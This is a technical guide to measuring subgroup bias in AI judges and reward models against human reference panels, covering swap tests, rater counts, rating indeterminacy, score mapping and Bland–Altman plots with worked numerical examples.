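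Language therefore belongs on the list for almost any multilingual scorer, but developers can't assume their scorer will err in the same direction as someone else's. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), an analysis of 1.07 million scores, recommends validating both the judge and the prompting method in each language before deployment. Yet the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes work that applied a judge to several languages without reporting its reliability in them.

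A scorer's training data may suggest which kinds of input to test. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a reward model built on a mostly Chinese-trained language model scored most consistently when the prompts were in Chinese. Two others, built on mostly English-trained models, tended to score more consistently in English. The paper suggests training data as the cause but doesn't test this.

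### What a swap test can miss

The reliability of a swap test depends on the quality of the swapped text. On the software-converted pairs, all 17 reward models that Mire and colleagues tested scored mainstream English higher than African American Language, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models favoured mainstream English, nine favoured African American Language and two showed no significant difference.

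The conversion software may be part of the reason. In an earlier validation of one of the two tools, speakers of the dialect rated its output 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural. The reward models' scores may therefore reflect unnatural English as well as dialect. But the human-written texts were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't usually score, so neither result is conclusive.

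Interference tests have the same weakness. A fat emulsion added to a specimen doesn't behave exactly like the fats in a patient's blood, so laboratories may also compare specimens from patients whose blood fats are naturally high.

Translation can also change the quality of an answer. Yin told the translating model to preserve every mistake, because a translation that corrected the worse answer would make the original human label wrong. An automatic check then flagged 19 of the 419 items for problems such as missing text or changed numbers. Excluding those items, the share of changed verdicts was still 9.1% to 13.8%. A mechanical check can't detect when a translation has fixed a flawed argument, so someone who reads both languages should look at a sample.

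The alternative is an observational comparison, in which the analyst sorts natural inputs into groups and measures the scorer's bias in each. This shows the errors real users would encounter, but not what causes them, because natural groups differ in many ways at once.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) makes a different kind of observational comparison, between reward models and the opinions of 60 demographic groups in US surveys. Seven reward models scored every possible answer to 493 survey questions. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched each group's answers. The closeness of the match depended mostly on the model, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

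Income, education, region and politics are related, so this comparison can't show which of them matters. It also measures whose opinions the models match, not whose questions they mis-score. For someone testing a scorer, it is mainly relevant to the reference panel, because who is on the panel may affect whether the scorer seems accurate or biased.

### How the scorer will be used

The use of the scores determines which of these errors matter most:

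| Use | Subgroups to consider first |
|---|---|
| Choosing among answers to the same prompt | Properties of the answers, such as length, vagueness, jargon and flattery |
| Applying one cut-off to answers from many prompts | Properties of the prompts as well, such as language, dialect and topic |
| Comparing two AI systems | The two systems' answers, and any style in which they differ |

Even in the first case, the prompt's language or dialect can matter if it changes the order of the answers, as Mire and colleagues found.

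A developer should also consider how often each kind of input occurs and how much harm a mistake would do. Medical questions might make up only 2% of the traffic and still be worth testing, because mistakes on them could be harmful. If a judge gives pass or fail verdicts, tasks on which wrong answers are common might also be worth testing, since some judges pass wrong answers. Each subgroup tested needs its own reference scores, so a developer can usually leave out a rare one where mistakes would do little harm.

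### Searching for unknown subgroups

Choosing inputs based on known errors and planned uses will miss problems that nobody has thought of. In *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, Mohtadi and Demartini (2026) looked for such problems in four AI judges that had decided whether documents were relevant to search queries. The data covered 97 queries and about 20,600 human judgments.

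The method has three steps:

1. A language model converts each pair of query and document into a vector, a list of numbers. Pairs with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. A clustering algorithm groups pairs whose vectors lie close together. It doesn't see the human or AI judgments.
3. The analyst measures how well the judge agrees with people within each cluster.

For the third step, Mohtadi and Demartini used a chance-corrected statistic called Gwet's AC1. The more familiar Cohen's kappa can fall to nearly zero in a cluster where almost every document is irrelevant, even if the judge and the human assessors agree on most of them.

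For some queries, agreement was high in one cluster and low in another. The researchers flagged the queries with the widest gaps and read the ten worst in each of two datasets. Many of these queries asked for definitions, and the judges tended to reject passages that described something without formally defining it.

The same problem appeared in both datasets, which is encouraging. But in each one, the researchers looked for the worst cases and then explained them. They did not predict that definitions would cause trouble and then test that prediction on new data.

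Without that test, a cluster can look bad by chance. Suppose a scorer is equally accurate on every kind of input, and an analyst divides 1,000 items into 50 clusters of 20. If individual differences have a standard deviation of 2 points, each cluster's measured bias has a standard error of 2/√20, or about 0.45 points. The highest of the 50 clusters will typically be about 1.0 point above the average, but that cluster's expected excess on 20 fresh items is zero.

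Real problems also tend to look larger than they are when found this way, because the clusters that look worst do so partly by chance. The analyst can avoid both errors by testing the clusters on data set aside before clustering or collected afterwards. All items that share a prompt should stay on the same side of the split.

The suspicious cluster also needs a definition that people can apply to new items, such as "asks what a term means". The analyst can then add the cluster to the list of subgroups and test it like the others, correcting for the number tested.

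### When one subgroup has harder questions

A subgroup can have a larger bias for reasons unrelated to the property that defines it. In this example, a judge is exactly right on easy questions and two points too generous on hard ones, whatever the language:

| Subgroup | Share of hard questions | Bias on easy questions | Bias on hard questions | Overall bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 0 | +2 | +0.4 |
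| Swahili | 60% | 0 | +2 | +1.2 |

The differential bias is 0.8 points, but language has no effect on the scores. Difficulty is a confounder because it differs between the languages and also affects the judge's error. Comparing the languages separately on hard and easy questions makes the gap disappear.

If Swahili speakers do ask harder questions, the answers they receive still get more inflated scores. The analyst should therefore report both the raw gap and the gap adjusted for question difficulty. The raw gap describes what happens in use, and the adjusted gap indicates whether to work on the judge's Swahili or on its handling of hard questions.

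Putting the same questions in every subgroup removes this confounder, but a model may still write worse answers in Swahili. Chung and Freienthal (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, tried to control for this by generating customer-support dialogues with identical settings in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. They attributed the inconsistent scoring they found to the judges. But identical settings can still produce better text in one language than in another, so human reference scores in each language would be stronger evidence.

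Zhou, Resck and colleagues compared translations of the same answers, so harder content couldn't explain the gap in scores between languages. They looked at how unfamiliar the text was to each reward model's underlying language model, measured by how low a probability that model assigned to the words. Answers in languages with less familiar text got higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81. Within a single language, however, less familiar chat answers mostly got lower scores. Language still predicted the scores after they adjusted for familiarity.

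In the Swahili example, familiarity differs from difficulty because the language itself makes the text unfamiliar. Adjusting for familiarity helps to explain the bias, but it would also remove part of the bias the analyst is trying to measure, so the main estimate of differential bias should not adjust for it.

### Categories or a continuous measure

An analyst can treat answer length as a set of groups or as a continuous measure, as with skin tone in the FDA's draft. Using the word count itself avoids having to justify a cutoff between short and long answers, such as 300 words.

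Rating texts on a continuous scale can give a different result from comparing matched pairs. Mire and colleagues also used software to rate how strongly each text resembled African American Language. One reward model scored the African American Language versions slightly higher in the human-written pairs, yet gave lower scores to texts with higher dialect ratings. The paired test compares two versions of the same message, but the correlation also compares different messages, so topic and length may have affected the correlation.

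The relationship may not be a straight line either. Across the 23 languages, the reward models' scores had a rank correlation of −0.81 with each language's share of web text, but an ordinary correlation of −0.58. Scores fell fairly steadily as the share rose, but not in a straight line. A plot would show this, and comparing a few broad groups helps check any fitted line.

Inputs can be grouped by language, but those that mix languages need a category of their own. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, an automatic language detector labelled 44% of the prompts as English. An analyst who relied on that detector would include these prompts in the English subgroup and distort the bias estimated for that subgroup.

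## Building the human reference scores and a common scale

Every subgroup on the list needs human reference scores. An oximeter's reference is a physical quantity that a laboratory instrument can measure, but a helpfulness score of 6 out of 10 doesn't correspond to anything physical. A human panel's average rating depends on who the raters are, how many of them rate each item and what instructions they receive.

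### How many raters

Averaging several ratings reduces the effect of any one rater's quirks. The Spearman–Brown formula shows by how much. If ρ₁ is the expected correlation between two raters' scores for the same items, the reliability of the mean of k raters is:

ρₖ = kρ₁ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ₁)

Reliability is the share of the variation in panel means that comes from differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender (2026), in *PainterBench*, used the formula to plan human ratings of drawings by AI agents. Their pilot, on 30 drawings, gave a ρ₁ of 0.33 for creativity, with a lower confidence bound of 0.21. They wanted a panel reliability of at least 0.75:

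| Raters per item | Reliability if ρ₁ is 0.33 | Reliability if ρ₁ is 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

To be safe, they planned for the lower bound and collected 12 ratings per drawing. The panel's reliability in the full study was 0.80. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that three to five raters is the usual number. That would have been too few here on either estimate.

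Some tasks need far fewer raters. The nine people in Tiwari's test of two local judges agreed so closely that their mean had a reliability of 0.996, and a single rater would have been almost as reliable. A short pilot is therefore more useful than a fixed rule. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) recommends starting with 12 raters and aiming for a reliability of 0.8. If 12 raters reach only 0.7, the formula gives about 21 as the number needed. Even at 0.8, a perfect scorer's correlation with the panel could be no higher than √0.8, or 0.89.

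Studies disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more items or more raters. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that it could be better to spend the budget on as many as 100 responses per item. The best choice seems to depend on the statistic. In a dataset of toxic comments, Pandita and colleagues needed only one rater per item to compare two models on accuracy, but about 10 to compare them on a measure that uses the whole spread of opinion.

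For estimating bias, adding items usually helps more than adding ratings per item, because random disagreement between raters averages out across items. Suppose the scorer's error and a single rater's error each have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 600 items rated once each, the standard error of the bias is 0.12 points. With 50 items rated 12 times each, it is 0.29 points. Several raters per item are still worth having on at least part of the sample, because noise in the reference makes the scorer look more erratic than it is.

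Severity, a rater's tendency to score everything high or low, doesn't average out across items. If severity varies between people with a standard deviation of 1 point, and three people rate all the English answers while another three rate all the Swahili ones, the gap between the panels has a standard error of about 0.8 points however many answers they rate. Pandita and colleagues saw a similar effect in simulations. When they accounted for different groups of people rating different batches of toxic comments, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500 on most measures. Bilingual raters who score both languages avoid the problem. Otherwise each subgroup needs a larger panel. In either case, the analyst should record who gave each rating.

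### Keeping the reference independent

Raters who can see the scorer's ratings may move their own towards them, which would make the differences look smaller than they are. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three people rated a sample of AI outputs without seeing the judge's scores. The judge averaged 3.85 on outputs from GPT models, against 3.52 from the raters, and 3.56 on outputs from Claude models, against 3.40. It therefore overscored GPT by 0.33 points and Claude by 0.16, a differential bias of 0.17 points in favour of GPT. The same three people rated both families, so if they were generally severe, that would cancel out of the 0.17-point difference.

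It also helps to hide from raters where an item came from. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender did not tell raters which drawings were machine-made, since people may mark down anything they believe an AI produced. A newer problem is that online raters may hand the work to an AI. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* warns that apps can now fill in rating forms automatically. The resulting scores could agree well with an AI judge without giving the developer any information about human judgment.

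Raters don't all have to score every item. In *iRULER* (2026), two English tutors both rated the same 24 essays and divided another 72 between them. The shared essays were used to measure their agreement, and dividing the rest meant each tutor rated 36 fewer essays. Having raters score a few of their own items again later also adds little work. Someone who changes their scores the second time may be careless or may find the scale vague. If raters repeat their own scores but disagree with one another, they are probably applying different standards.

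Adjudication, in which another person settles disagreements between raters, is useful for correcting slips such as misreading the question. The analyst should choose which items to adjudicate by how far the raters disagree with each other, never by how far they disagree with the scorer. If an adjudicator re-examines only the items on which the raters and the scorer differ, the corrections will mostly move the reference towards the scorer, and mistakes that the raters and the scorer share will remain. The original ratings are worth keeping, because some disagreements don't come from slips.

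### When several ratings are reasonable

Adding raters won't produce a single correct score for an item that has more than one reasonable rating. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater could defend several ratings of the same item. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another.

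Most studies use forced-choice rating, in which people must pick one option even when several could reasonably apply. In response-set rating, they mark every option that could reasonably apply. Suppose ten people rate two comments, A and B, and each gets five votes for "toxic" and five for "not toxic". Five people are sure A is toxic and five are sure it isn't, while all ten think either answer is defensible for B and choose at random. Forced choice gives identical data for the two comments. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the underlying opinions can't be recovered from such data unless the task tells raters what to do when in doubt.

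This can look like differential bias. Take a judge that agrees completely with people about which comments are open to either answer. In those cases the judge always answers "toxic", while people split evenly:

| Subgroup | Comments open to either answer | Judge's excess of "toxic" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 10% | 5 points |
| Swahili | 40% | 20 points |

The 15-point gap affects Swahili speakers whose comments a filter removes. It comes from how the judge scores uncertain cases, so a clearer instruction might fix it, but more Swahili training data probably wouldn't.

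Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 30% worse than those chosen with response sets. On a toxicity task, agreement with forced-choice ratings ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh, although Mistral Small was the best judge. That finding depends on an assumption, because the existing human data were all forced-choice and the researchers had to simulate the response sets. The models are also old, but the loss of information from forced choice is a mathematical result and applies to newer judges too.

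They prefer to settle the doubt in the instructions, for example with a "maybe" option that raters must use whenever both answers are reasonable. Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. A developer who already has forced-choice ratings can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In their experiments, 100 items were enough to recover most of the benefit.

The framework covers categories and short ordered scales, but not scores from 0 to 100. As an untested extension, raters could give the lowest and highest scores they consider reasonable, and the analyst could count how often the scorer's score falls outside that range.

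### When the raters are biased

A panel can also agree and be wrong. If raters give lower scores to answers in a dialect they look down on, a fair scorer will appear too generous to that dialect, and a scorer with the same bias as the raters will appear fair.

There are several ways to find out whether the scorer or the panel is at fault:

- **Items with checkable answers.** A proof is valid or it isn't, and code passes its tests or fails them. If a solution is equally correct in two dialects, whoever scores its correctness lower in one of them is wrong. This says little about tone or helpfulness.
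- **A swap test on the panel.** Some raters see an answer in one dialect and others see the same answer in another. If their scores differ, the panel is at least part of the problem.
- **A second panel.** Subject experts, or fluent speakers of the dialect, rate the same items. If the scorer's apparent bias mostly disappears, the original panel was probably the cause.

Even an ordinary change in who sits on the human panel can affect how closely AI judges agree with it. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared the average scores of six AI judges with those of six men and of six women, all graduate students. It used an intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement, which falls if one side scores consistently higher than the other. On a 0-to-10 scale, the judges' agreement was 0.751 with the men and 0.805 with the women. The men also agreed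 less with each other on this scale (0.836, against 0.932 for the women), so the difference doesn't show a bias towards women's opinions. On a 0-to-5 scale, the judges agreed slightly better with the men.

Comparing human and AI ratings against something countable, such as word count, can mislead when the human ratings are noisy. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had people and AI judges rate how verbose 25 language models were. Across the models, the judges' ratings correlated 0.87 with word count and the human ratings only 0.44, which Contreras takes as evidence that the judges rely too much on length. But the human averages for verbosity had a reliability of just 0.31, so they couldn't have correlated with anything much above √0.31, or 0.56. Correcting for this by dividing 0.44 by 0.56 gives about 0.79, so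 most of the apparent contrast may be due to noise in the human ratings.

### Which scale to use

The scorer and the panel should use the same scale wherever possible. Li and colleagues tested three of them, with 12 people and six AI judges scoring 150 items from six benchmarks. Everyone could use fractions, so only the range of numbers changed:

| Scale | Agreement between people and judges | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
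|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The 0-to-5 scale performed best, but the differences were small for 150 items, and the ranking of the scales varied by task. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, the 0-to-10 scale gave the best agreement. A developer would do better to pilot two scales on their own task than to adopt 0 to 5 on this evidence.

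Agreement varied much more between tasks than between scales. On the 0-to-5 scale, it was 0.905 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.517 for MT-Bench. Pooling the tasks also hid how little the judges agreed among themselves on some of them. The reliability of their average was 0.944 overall, but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on summaries. The human panel's reliability on those two tasks was 0.899 and 0.930.

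An analyst cannot safely convert scores from one scale to another by arithmetic. Li and colleagues had Mistral-7B, a small and now dated model, score the same MT-Bench answers on three scales. After they converted the scores to a common range, agreement among the three sets of scores was only 0.479.

### Putting rewards on the reference scale

When automated scores have known end points, the simplest way to convert them is to stretch their range to fit the human scale. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) does this to match human ratings from 1 to 5. Rewards have no inherent scale or end points, so the analyst has to fit a mapping from rewards to panel scores, using a sample that pools all the subgroups. The items used for fitting should be separate from the test items. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends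 the same separation when tuning a judge.

In this example, the line fitted to the pooled sample is: score = 5 + 2 × reward. On the test items, people rate the English and Swahili answers equally highly:

| Subgroup | Panel mean | Mean reward | Mean mapped score | Bias with one pooled line | Bias with a line for each language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.0 | 0.8 | 6.6 | +0.6 | about 0 |
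| Swahili | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.4 | −0.6 | about 0 |

The pooled line shows a differential bias of 1.2 points. Separate lines can't measure this bias, because a least-squares line always passes through the average of the data used to fit it. The Swahili line would convert the average Swahili reward into the average Swahili panel score, however much the reward model had under-scored Swahili. Separate lines may still be a reasonable way to correct the bias later.

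A pooled line also sets the overall bias to about zero, so only the differential bias is meaningful for a reward model.

The mapping can also create a false gap. When rewards are noisy, least squares makes the line too flat and pulls every mapped score towards the overall mean. Suppose people rate the English answers 7 on average and the Swahili answers 5, the reward model is equally accurate in both languages, and the line is half as steep as it should be. The mapped means are then 6.5 and 5.5, so the model appears to score English half a point too low and Swahili half a point too high. Scaling the rewards to have the same mean and standard deviation as the panel scores usually reduces this distortion. Including a similar mix of good and bad answers in each language removes most of it.

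Bradley–Terry training also leaves an arbitrary offset on each prompt's rewards. If a developer applies one cut-off across prompts, the offsets cause errors and belong in the analysis. If the rewards only rank answers to the same prompt, the analyst can subtract each prompt's average from both the rewards and the panel scores before fitting the slope. This subtraction also removes any effect of the prompt's language, so the test can only detect bias related to the answers, such as their length.

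Standardising the human scores can cause a similar mistake. To remove differences in severity between raters, Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender subtracted each rater's mean score and divided by that rater's standard deviation. If some raters had seen only Swahili answers and others only English ones, this would have given both languages the same average, even if the answers differed in quality. To avoid this, each rater's batch should contain a mix of subgroups.

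### Covering the whole range

Each subgroup should include bad answers as well as good ones, for the same reason that the FDA sets quotas for blood saturation.

A wider range of quality can also raise a correlation a lot, even if the scorer's errors stay the same size. If those errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, the scorer's correlation with the panel is 0.45 when the panel's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 0.89 when the panel's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points.

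Contreras could afford human ratings for only 300 of 2,500 responses, and chose them to include low, middle and high judge scores. On those 300, each model's average human rating for guardedness (caution and refusals) correlated with its average judge rating at 0.78. The correlation was 0.63 when the same human averages were compared with judge averages over all 2,500 responses. Contreras warns that the deliberately wide range of scores raises the agreement on the 300. It is unclear how much of the difference this explains, because the lower correlation also compares ratings of partly different responses.

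Selecting items by the scorer's own scores can also hide bias. Suppose a judge is one point harsher on Swahili, and the analyst picks equal numbers of English and Swahili answers from each band of judge scores. The Swahili answers in the high bands will include more that the judge happened to overrate. If the standard deviation is 2 points for quality and 1 point for the judge's random error, the measured gap shrinks to about 0.8 points. Weighting each band back to its natural share of the subgroup corrects this. Collecting answers from both weak and strong models may be simpler, because it gives a wide range of quality without using the judge.

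### What can be checked without a reference

Some judges are unusable for reasons that need no human ratings to discover. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, screened five judges for an AI system that coaches dental-hygiene students. Each judge scored 1,200 responses on seven criteria, mostly from 0 to 1. The checks turned up a variety of problems:

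- Gemma-4-31B-it failed to return 1.6% of its scores.
- Qwen3.8-27B gave values between the permitted levels 8% of the time.
- GPT-6.1 Sol gave every response full marks for following instructions in four of the six sets of responses.
- Granite-4.2-30B barely reacted to 35 responses that had run on until they hit the length limit, nearly all of them ending in repeated, irrelevant or invented text. Its average relevance score for them was 0.01 lower than for the others, while the other four judges' averages fell by 0.37 to 0.55.

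DeShong and colleagues also tested whether judges favoured models from their own family, and found no case that met their criterion. Developers can run all these checks separately for each subgroup. If a judge returns no score for 1% of English answers but 10% of Yoruba ones, a developer can fix that problem before paying any raters.

Another simple check is to correlate scores with a surface feature. For an existing scorer trained on human drawings, the rank correlation between the score and the amount of ink on the canvas was 0.69 on human drawings and 0.86 on AI drawings. Dalumura Hettige and Oppenlaender decided not to use the scorer.

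Comparing judges with each other is less informative, because they may share the same errors. DeShong and colleagues kept judges that agreed with two larger commercial models about as well as those two agreed with each other, and they acknowledge that this can't establish accuracy. When judges disagree, the comparison also can't show which is better. GPT-6.1 Sol gave one model's responses an average correctness score of 0.73, while Granite-4.2-30B gave them 0.95. To find out which is more accurate, the researchers propose having dental-hygiene experts grade the responses without seeing any judge's scores, but they have not yet done so.

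## Plotting judge and human differences by subgroup

Once a judge and a human panel use the same scale, an analyst can show the differences between their scores for all the answers on a Bland–Altman plot, with lines for the bias and the limits of agreement. Giving each subgroup its own colour and lines lets the analyst check for differential bias.

In this invented example, an AI judge and a human panel score 250 answers from 0 to 10. Of these, 200 are in standard English and 50 are in second-language English, meaning the writer learned English after another language. Each answer responds to a different prompt.

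### From pairs of scores to limits of agreement

Each answer becomes one point on the plot. The vertical position is the difference, judge minus panel, and the horizontal position is the average of the two scores. Four of the answers might look like this:

| Subgroup | Judge | Panel | Difference (vertical) | Average (horizontal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 | 6.4 | +0.6 | 6.7 |
| Standard | 5 | 5.8 | −0.8 | 5.4 |
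| Second-language | 7 | 5.2 | +1.8 | 6.1 |
| Second-language | 4 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 4.2 |

For n answers with differences dᵢ, the analyst then calculates:

- Bias: d̄ = Σdᵢ / n
- Standard deviation of the differences: s = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1))
- Limits of agreement: d̄ − 1.96s and d̄ + 1.96s

These give three horizontal lines, each an estimate that needs a confidence interval. Bland and Altman give the standard error of the bias as s/√n and that of each limit as about √(3s²/n), which is about 1.7 times as large. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus t standard errors, where t comes from the t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and is close to 2 for all but small samples.

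Small samples leave the limits of agreement very uncertain. With 17 people in Bland and Altman's peak-flow example, the lower limit was −79.7 litres a minute, but its confidence interval ran from −114.3 to −45.1.

The invented data give these results:

| | Answers | Bias (95% interval) | SD | Limits of agreement | 95% interval for upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | +0.10 (−0.07 to 0.27) | 1.2 | −2.3 to +2.5 | 2.2 to 2.7 |
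| Second-language | 50 | +0.80 (0.37 to 1.23) | 1.5 | −2.1 to +3.7 | 3.0 to 4.5 |
| All | 250 | +0.24 (0.08 to 0.40) | 1.3 | −2.3 to +2.8 | 2.5 to 3.1 |

### What the pooled plot hides

The pooled plot looks unremarkable. The judge scores about a quarter of a point too high on average, and if the differences within each subgroup are roughly normal, about 13 of the 250 points lie outside the limits, which is the expected 5%. Yet about six of those 13 points are second-language answers, though such answers are only a fifth of the data.

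The differential bias is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 points. Its standard error combines the two subgroups:

√(1.2²/200 + 1.5²/50) = 0.23

The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about 0.25 to 1.15. It excludes zero, so the data are hard to reconcile with no gap, but whether a gap of 0.70 is tolerable depends on the acceptance margin. Calculating this interval directly is better than checking whether the two subgroups' own intervals overlap, because those can overlap even when the interval for the gap excludes zero.

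The gap barely widens the pooled limits. If a subgroup makes up a share p of the data and its bias differs by Δ from the bias in the rest, the gap adds p(1 − p)Δ² to the variance of the differences. Here that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.70², or 0.08, which raises the pooled standard deviation from 1.26 to 1.29.

The contrast is larger for individual writers. If the differences between judge and human scores are normally distributed, the judge overrates 21% of second-language answers by more than two points, compared with 6% of standard answers.

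Pooled limits can be too narrow for a subgroup. The pooled upper limit of +2.8, for example, is almost a full point too low for second-language answers. Bland and Altman concluded that when differences vary with the size of the measurement, ordinary limits would tend to be too wide and so shouldn't lead anyone to accept a poor instrument, but this doesn't extend to subgroups. The pooled limits in their oximeter example, −2.0 to 2.8 percentage points, couldn't have shown whether the device read differently on dark skin.

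If a plot has 200 points in one colour and 50 in another, the larger subgroup can cover the smaller one. Plotting each subgroup in its own panel, side by side with identical axes, avoids this.

### Average or reference on the horizontal axis

Although the panel is the reference, putting its score on the horizontal axis creates a downward slope over many answers, even if the judge treats good and bad answers alike. This happens because the panel's random error appears on both axes. If the panel happens to score an answer too high, the point moves right and also down, because the difference (judge minus panel) gets smaller.

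In the title of a 1995 paper on the problem, Bland and Altman call plotting against the standard method "misleading". On a plot against the average, an upward error by the judge moves a point right and up, while one by the panel moves it right and down. The two effects cancel if both errors are equally large.

They often aren't with AI judges. The next table shows the false slopes for a judge with no bias at any level of quality. True quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point.

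| SD of the panel's random error | False slope against the average | False slope against the panel's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.29 | −0.50 |

So plotting against the reference is better when the panel is much more precise than the judge, as with Tiwari's nine raters, who almost always agreed. Plotting against the average is better when the panel is about as noisy as the judge, or noisier. MedCalc's *Bland-Altman plot*, a manual page for statistical software, offers both versions. The choice affects only apparent slopes, because the bias, the limits and the differential bias depend only on the differences.

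Grouping answers by their reference score can also produce a false gap between subgroups. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) had a fine-tuned Gemma model score 12,100 English essays by test-takers with 11 first languages. Human raters had placed 61% of the German speakers' essays in the top of three score bands, compared with 17% of the Japanese speakers'. Gayed therefore compared the model's scores within each band. In every band, the model scored essays by speakers of European languages higher than those by speakers of East Asian languages.

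This may be bias, but the middle band covers human scores from 2.5 to 3.5, and the German speakers' essays in it may on average have been nearer the top. An analyst can't check this by subtracting one score from the other, because the public data give only the band for each essay.

### Four patterns to look for

The simplest pattern is an offset, where one subgroup's points sit higher or lower than the other's by about the same amount across the whole plot. The differential bias describes this pattern well.

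A slope in the plot suggests proportional bias, meaning that the difference between judge and human changes with the size of the score. In *Performance of ChatGPT on optometry and vision science exam questions*, three OpenAI models and a human marked the same exam answers. The models and the human broadly agreed on the good answers, but the gap between their marks widened on the weaker ones. The human's lowest mark was 45, while GPT-3.5's was 70.

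A slope, like question difficulty, can be mistaken for differential bias. If a judge scores weak answers too high in general, and the second-language answers are weaker on average, both colours will follow the same sloping line. Two parallel lines would suggest an offset between the groups as well as a slope, and regression can estimate the two separately.

Some apparent slopes come from how the analyst sorts the data. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) compared human and judge ratings of how biased an answer was. People gave higher ratings than the judge where the judge's were low, and slightly lower ratings where the judge's were high. People may have used a narrower range, but random error in the judge's scores would also cause some of this pattern, because the answers with the lowest judge scores include many that the judge happened to underrate.

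In a fan, the points spread out towards one end. Bland and Altman's example was a heart measurement where the differences between the two methods grew with the size of the measurement. They took logarithms, which turns the limits of agreement into ratios, and found that one method could read from 20% below the other to 27% above it. Taking logarithms rarely suits judge scores, since zero has no logarithm and an answer scored 6 isn't twice as good as one scored 3.

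The limits can instead vary along the axis. The analyst measures how far each difference lies from the bias, ignoring sign, and fits a line to these distances, c₀ + c₁A, where A is the average score. If the bias itself is constant, the formula in MedCalc's *Bland–Altman Plot* handbook entry reduces to:

Limits at A = bias ± 2.46(c₀ + c₁A)

The factor 2.46 is 1.96 × √(π/2), which converts an average distance into 1.96 standard deviations for a normal distribution. If the average distance is 1.4 points for weak answers and 0.6 for strong ones, the limits are 3.4 and 1.5 points either side of the bias, respectively.

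The last pattern is a wider spread in one subgroup, as with the second-language answers. Either the judge or the panel may be less consistent on them. Suppose a single rater's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point. If five people rated each standard answer and only one person rated each second-language answer, that alone would account for the difference between 1.2 and 1.5. The analyst should check the number of raters before attributing the wider spread to the judge.

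### Several answers to one prompt

Several answers to one prompt provide less evidence than the same number of answers to different prompts, just as repeated oximeter readings from one person provide less evidence than readings from different people. Bland and Altman described a method for handling repeated observations on one person in a 2007 paper, and it also works with prompts in place of people.

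A one-way analysis of variance on the differences, with prompts as the groups, gives a mean square between prompts (MSB) and one within prompts (MSW). With k prompts and m answers to each:

- Variance within prompts: σ²w = MSW
- Variance between prompts: σ²p = (MSB − MSW) / m, or zero if this is negative
- Limits of agreement: bias ± 1.96√(σ²p + σ²w)
- Standard error of the bias: √(σ²p/k + σ²w/(km))

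If prompts have different numbers of answers, m in the second line becomes (N − Σmᵢ²/N) / (k − 1), where N is the total number of answers and mᵢ is the number for prompt i. The standard error then needs adjusting too, which is one reason to use the bootstrap described below.

The limits of agreement usually change little, but the standard error can change a lot. Suppose the 50 second-language answers came from only ten prompts, with standard deviations of 0.9 between prompts and 1.2 within them. The total standard deviation is still 1.5, but the standard error of this subgroup's bias rises from 0.21 to 0.33. If each standard answer still had its own prompt, the interval for the differential bias would widen from (0.25, 1.15) to about (−0.06, 1.46). The measured gap would still be 0.70, but the interval would now include zero.

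Bootstrapping by prompt gets a similar result with fewer assumptions:

1. Draw prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data.
2. Keep every answer to each drawn prompt. If a prompt has answers in both subgroups, keep both sets.
3. Recalculate the biases, the limits and the gap.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

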